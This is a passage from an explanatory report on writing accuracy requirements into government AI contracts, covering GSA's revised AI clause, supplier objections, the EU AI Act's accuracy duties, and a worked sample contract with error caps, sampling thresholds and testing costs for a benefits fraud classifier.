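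The June draft let the government test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it relied on them to take action over bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy helps prevent suppliers from training their models on the answers. But a supplier cannot contest a score without seeing how the government calculated it, so fairness requires some disclosure once money is at stake.

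A right to test can also count against a buyer that never uses it, as with military testers' access to training data. The office could state in the contract that the clause allows but does not require it to test, and that the supplier must report declines in performance whether or not the office tests.

The final wording lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. This is the most useful right in the clause for people who might be harmed by wrong answers, because an official can act on a worrying pattern without first proving a breach.

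Termination for cause is different because the government must identify a failure. According to Will, the clause then limits the supplier's liability for decommissioning (taking the system out of service) to 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. As Will describes it, the cap covers decommissioning costs, not every loss from bad answers. GSA's June draft would have let each contracting officer choose the percentage. It also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

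These terms allow the office to add an error rate to its own order. It could require the assistant to answer at least 92% of a secret set of 1,000 eligibility questions correctly, and use the clause's testing right to check. Wiley reports that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so the supplier's website conditions could not remove that right.

### Suppliers' objections and GSA's reply

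Most of the suppliers' published objections are to the June draft. Palantir, which sells a platform that can run other companies' models, said it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of "a third party's probabilistic AI system" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia complained that the draft put duties on publishers of open models who might never handle government data. BSA, a software industry association, warned that the draft would limit federal access to cutting-edge AI.

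The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of government suppliers, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can be responsible only for matters within their control, and that many of them cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

The point about control is fair, because a company that builds a product on another firm's model may have no say when that firm retires or changes it. The final clause partly accounts for this. When someone else controls a model's retirement, the supplier must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement.

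The complaint that AI is probabilistic is weaker, because a supplier can still promise an error rate. A specific rate might even suit suppliers better than "reasonable efforts", because they would know when they had done enough. A company that resells someone else's model would charge more for that promise or ask the model maker for a matching one.

At a listening session on 14 July, GSA officials asked for specific and actionable suggestions, Alston & Bird reports. After receiving more than 75 written comments, GSA made several changes that suppliers had wanted. The clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, and its duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. A GSA spokesperson said the changes reduced duplicative burdens, clarified obligations and improved "commercial workability". The changes address the complaint about who is responsible more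 than the question of how accurate a model must be.

GSA also dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, as saying "Hallelujah." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which she found unclear. This makes counting errors difficult, because two testers could agree on every answer the assistant gave and still report different failure rates if they disagreed about what was ideological.

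### The White House memo and the EU's rule

The White House budget office's memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies buy AI. Under the memo, agencies should favour performance-based contracts, which describe the results a buyer wants, and should provide for testing and monitoring. The memo does not set an accuracy figure. It applies to agencies, not suppliers, so a supplier must meet a given error rate only if the agency puts that rate in the contract.

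The EU's AI Act binds suppliers directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits, so the Act could well cover a European version of the fraud classifier. The Act gives no percentage, but the supplier must state the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics used in the instructions.

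The technical documentation must also state how accurate the system is for the specific people or groups on whom the supplier intends it to be used. If recent movers count as such a group, the supplier of the classifier with 3% and 23% error rates would have to report the 23%. The supplier could argue that movers are not a relevant group, since nobody designed the program for them in particular. A buyer can avoid that argument by naming recent movers in the contract.

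A European buyer would therefore have a figure from the supplier that it could copy into its contract as a warranty. The Act does not make the figure a warranty automatically. Suppliers that break the duties on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the fines go to public funds, so a buyer that wants a refund still needs a contract term.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as welfare until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their original April 2025 deadline. A buyer that wants documented group results before the duties apply should ask for them in its contract.

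Even a finished standard may cover only how to measure accuracy, because choosing the required level is not purely technical. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing a threshold is a value judgment. For example, the fraud classifier currently misses 100 frauds and flags 400 honest claims in every 10,000, an error rate of 5%. Suppose a stricter setting would lower the error rate to 3% by flagging only 100 honest claims, but would miss 200 frauds.

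The stricter setting falsely accuses 300 fewer honest people but misses 100 more frauds. It makes fewer errors overall, but it is better only if accusing three honest people is worse than missing one fraud. An engineer can report the numbers, but somebody accountable to the public should make the choice and write down the reasons before a supplier or a claimant asks for them.

### Can public buyers set and check a threshold?

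Many public buyers may not be ready to do this. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with city employees in seven US cities and reports that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. A city that starts with a free trial, for example, may never reach the stage where anyone would write down an error rate. Interviews in seven cities cannot show how common this is nationwide, but they are good evidence of how a purchase can bypass the staff who are supposed to check it.

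Buyers who lack their own testers tend to rely on what suppliers report. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, publishes a fact sheet on which suppliers answer questions about topics such as performance and bias. Asking every supplier the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, but the supplier still chooses the test cases and does the measuring. Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, could have entered its advertised 98% accuracy on such a form.

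A self-report is more useful if the contract makes it binding. The agency could attach the completed form to the contract, have the supplier warrant the figures, and rerun part of the test on its own cases. A supplier that expected this would probably report lower, more honest figures.

### A sample requirement

The benefits agency could combine the best parts of these rules with the protections from the earlier cases. Its contract might say:

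1. **Overall cap.** In each quarter, the program must be wrong in no more than 5% of all claims and must catch at least 70% of frauds.
2. **Group caps.** It must be wrong in no more than 10% of claims from each of three groups: people who moved house in the past year, people who apply on paper and people who use an interpreter.
3. **Repeated causes.** The supplier has 30 days to correct any pattern of errors that the agency can reproduce. After that, no more than two of 100 saved test cases with the pattern may fail.
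4. **Case-level results.** For every claim, the supplier provides the score, the threshold, the program version and the result. It keeps a working copy of each version for two years.
5. **Monitoring.** The agency tests fresh claims every quarter after acceptance. The supplier reports any decline within seven days of identifying it.
6. **Other rights.** Accepting errors within the caps, or taking payment for errors above them, waives no other right. This includes the right to terminate and rights over hidden defects, false reports and unlawful results.

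The minimum for catching frauds rules out a program that never flags anyone.

We can apply this to the classifier that errs on 23% of claims from recent movers, who file a tenth of all claims, and on 3% of the rest. Suppose it handles 10,000 claims a quarter and catches enough fraud. For each claim the agency tests, a specialist paid $60 an hour takes half an hour to establish the right answer, so each test costs $30.

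| Part | What happens | Is it a breach? | Main cost each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cap | 500 errors, exactly 5% | No | $30,000 to test 1,000 random claims |
| Group caps | 230 errors among 1,000 movers, where the cap allows 100 | Yes | $4,200 to test 140 extra claims, plus a higher price |
| Repeated causes | The supplier corrects a pattern and it returns | Yes, above two failures in 100 | The supplier's time to rerun saved cases |
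| Case-level results | The agency looks for other groups | Only if the supplier withholds results | About $1,000 for two days of analysis |
| Monitoring | The supplier finds a decline | Only if it reports late | The supplier's own checks |
| Other rights | Errors stay within the caps | Not without some other violation | Some extra legal risk in the price |

The contract also has to say when a test result proves a breach. For the overall cap, the agency could set the line at 63 errors in 1,000 random claims. A program with a true rate of exactly 5% would reach that line by chance about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 7%, as in the agency's original complaint, would reach it about 82% of the time. A supplier that aimed for 4% would almost never reach it. (The same 1,000 claims contain only about 50 frauds, so they give a rough check on the 70% minimum.)

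A much smaller sample is enough for the movers, because their error rate is so far above the cap. If the threshold is 16 errors in 100 claims, a program with a 23% error rate reaches it 97% of the time, and one with exactly 10% reaches it 4% of the time. But testing three groups every quarter for two years creates 24 chances for a false alarm, so the agency could wait to declare a breach until a second sample of 100 new claims also reached the threshold. A program at exactly 10% in every group would then have about a 4% chance of a false finding over the two years, and the agency would still catch the 23% rate about 94% of the time in any one quarter.

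The extra testing is cheap because the random sample already contains about 100 movers. If the other two groups each make up 3% of claims, the agency needs only about 70 more claims from each. A second sample would cost another $3,000.

### What the group cap is worth

Cutting the movers' error rate from 23% to 10% would prevent 130 errors a quarter. At $400 of staff time per error, as in the earlier example, that saves $52,000 a quarter, or $47,800 after the cost of the extra testing. The agency could therefore pay the supplier up to about $191,000 more a year for the group caps and still break even, without counting the value of sparing honest people a false accusation.

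If the supplier breaks the cap, the agency could charge the same $400 for each excess error. It would have to estimate the number from its tests. If the two samples contained 46 errors in 200 claims, the best estimate would be 130 excess errors and a payment of $52,000, with a statistical uncertainty range of about $29,000 to $75,000. The contract should make the best estimate final, or the two sides may spend more disputing the payment than it is worth. It should also state that these payments do not limit the right to terminate, as Indiana's contract with IBM did.

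### Patterns, records and late notice

A program can meet both caps and still break the rule on repeated causes. Suppose the supplier reports that it has corrected false flags on claims with two addresses in the same year, and the error rate falls to 9% for movers and 3.6% overall. If the agency reruns its 100 saved cases and 12 fail, the supplier has broken its contract.

The Post Office's version of this rule allowed no repeats, which would be too strict for a learned model. Allowing two failures in 100 makes the rule easier for a supplier to accept. The agency should keep some of the cases secret, or the supplier could correct only those 100.

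Storing case-level results costs little, but the agency can lose its claim over a hidden fault if nobody examines them. So the two days of analysis each quarter are worth protecting when budgets are tight. If the analyst finds a group that nobody named, the agency can use the earlier approach of testing fresh claims from that group before calling it a breach.

The GSA clause has a related rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps, the sources the agent retrieved and which people could review its work, so far as the system performs and records these things. Zava notes that the clause includes a warning that the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. The benefits agency can count errors without such an explanation, but it needs to know the program's decision, the version that made it, and the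 right answer.

A supplier can also breach the contract by giving late notice, even if error rates stay within the caps. Suppose an update raises the movers' error rate from 9% to 23%. The supplier identifies the problem on 10 July but doesn't tell the agency until 30 September, 75 days after the notice deadline. About 11 movers file claims each day, so the delay leads to about 115 more wrong results than if the agency had gone back to the old version on the deadline. The agency's own sample might not have revealed the change until the end of the quarter.

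Each new version needs a new test, because the old version's accuracy is a poor predictor of its replacement's. GSA's clause requires reasonable efforts to let the government try a replacement model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Models can turn over quickly. Zava gives the example of a Claude model dated September 2025, which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 would retire two months later. An agency that had tested and accepted a product built on that model would have had to replace the model about 14 months after its date.

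Checking 1,140 new claims by hand would take 570 hours, more than a month's work for three people. But the agency can immediately run the replacement on old claims whose right answers it already knows, then check fewer recent claims by hand. It therefore has good reason to save every test it pays for.

### Limits of the no-waiver term

The last part of the requirement protects the agency when the supplier has broken another rule, for example by falsifying the test. It does not make any of the 500 tolerated errors a breach. If the program stays within every cap and the supplier has kept its other promises, the agency has no claim merely because it is disappointed.

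American courts sometimes hold that a buyer has waived the no-waiver term itself by acting for long enough as if the cap did not matter. The agency should therefore send a short letter of objection whenever a quarterly result exceeds a cap, even if it keeps using the program.

Testing and analysis would cost the agency about $35,000 a quarter. If it pays the supplier $1 million a year, that adds about 14% to the cost of the program. A large state agency might accept that, but a small city probably would not. Most of the money goes toward checking the overall cap, since detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes far more cases than detecting a 23% error rate in one group. A small city with $3,000 to spend could do better by testing 100 claims from the group it is most worried about. It could also share a larger test with other cities that use the same program, if their claims are similar enough.
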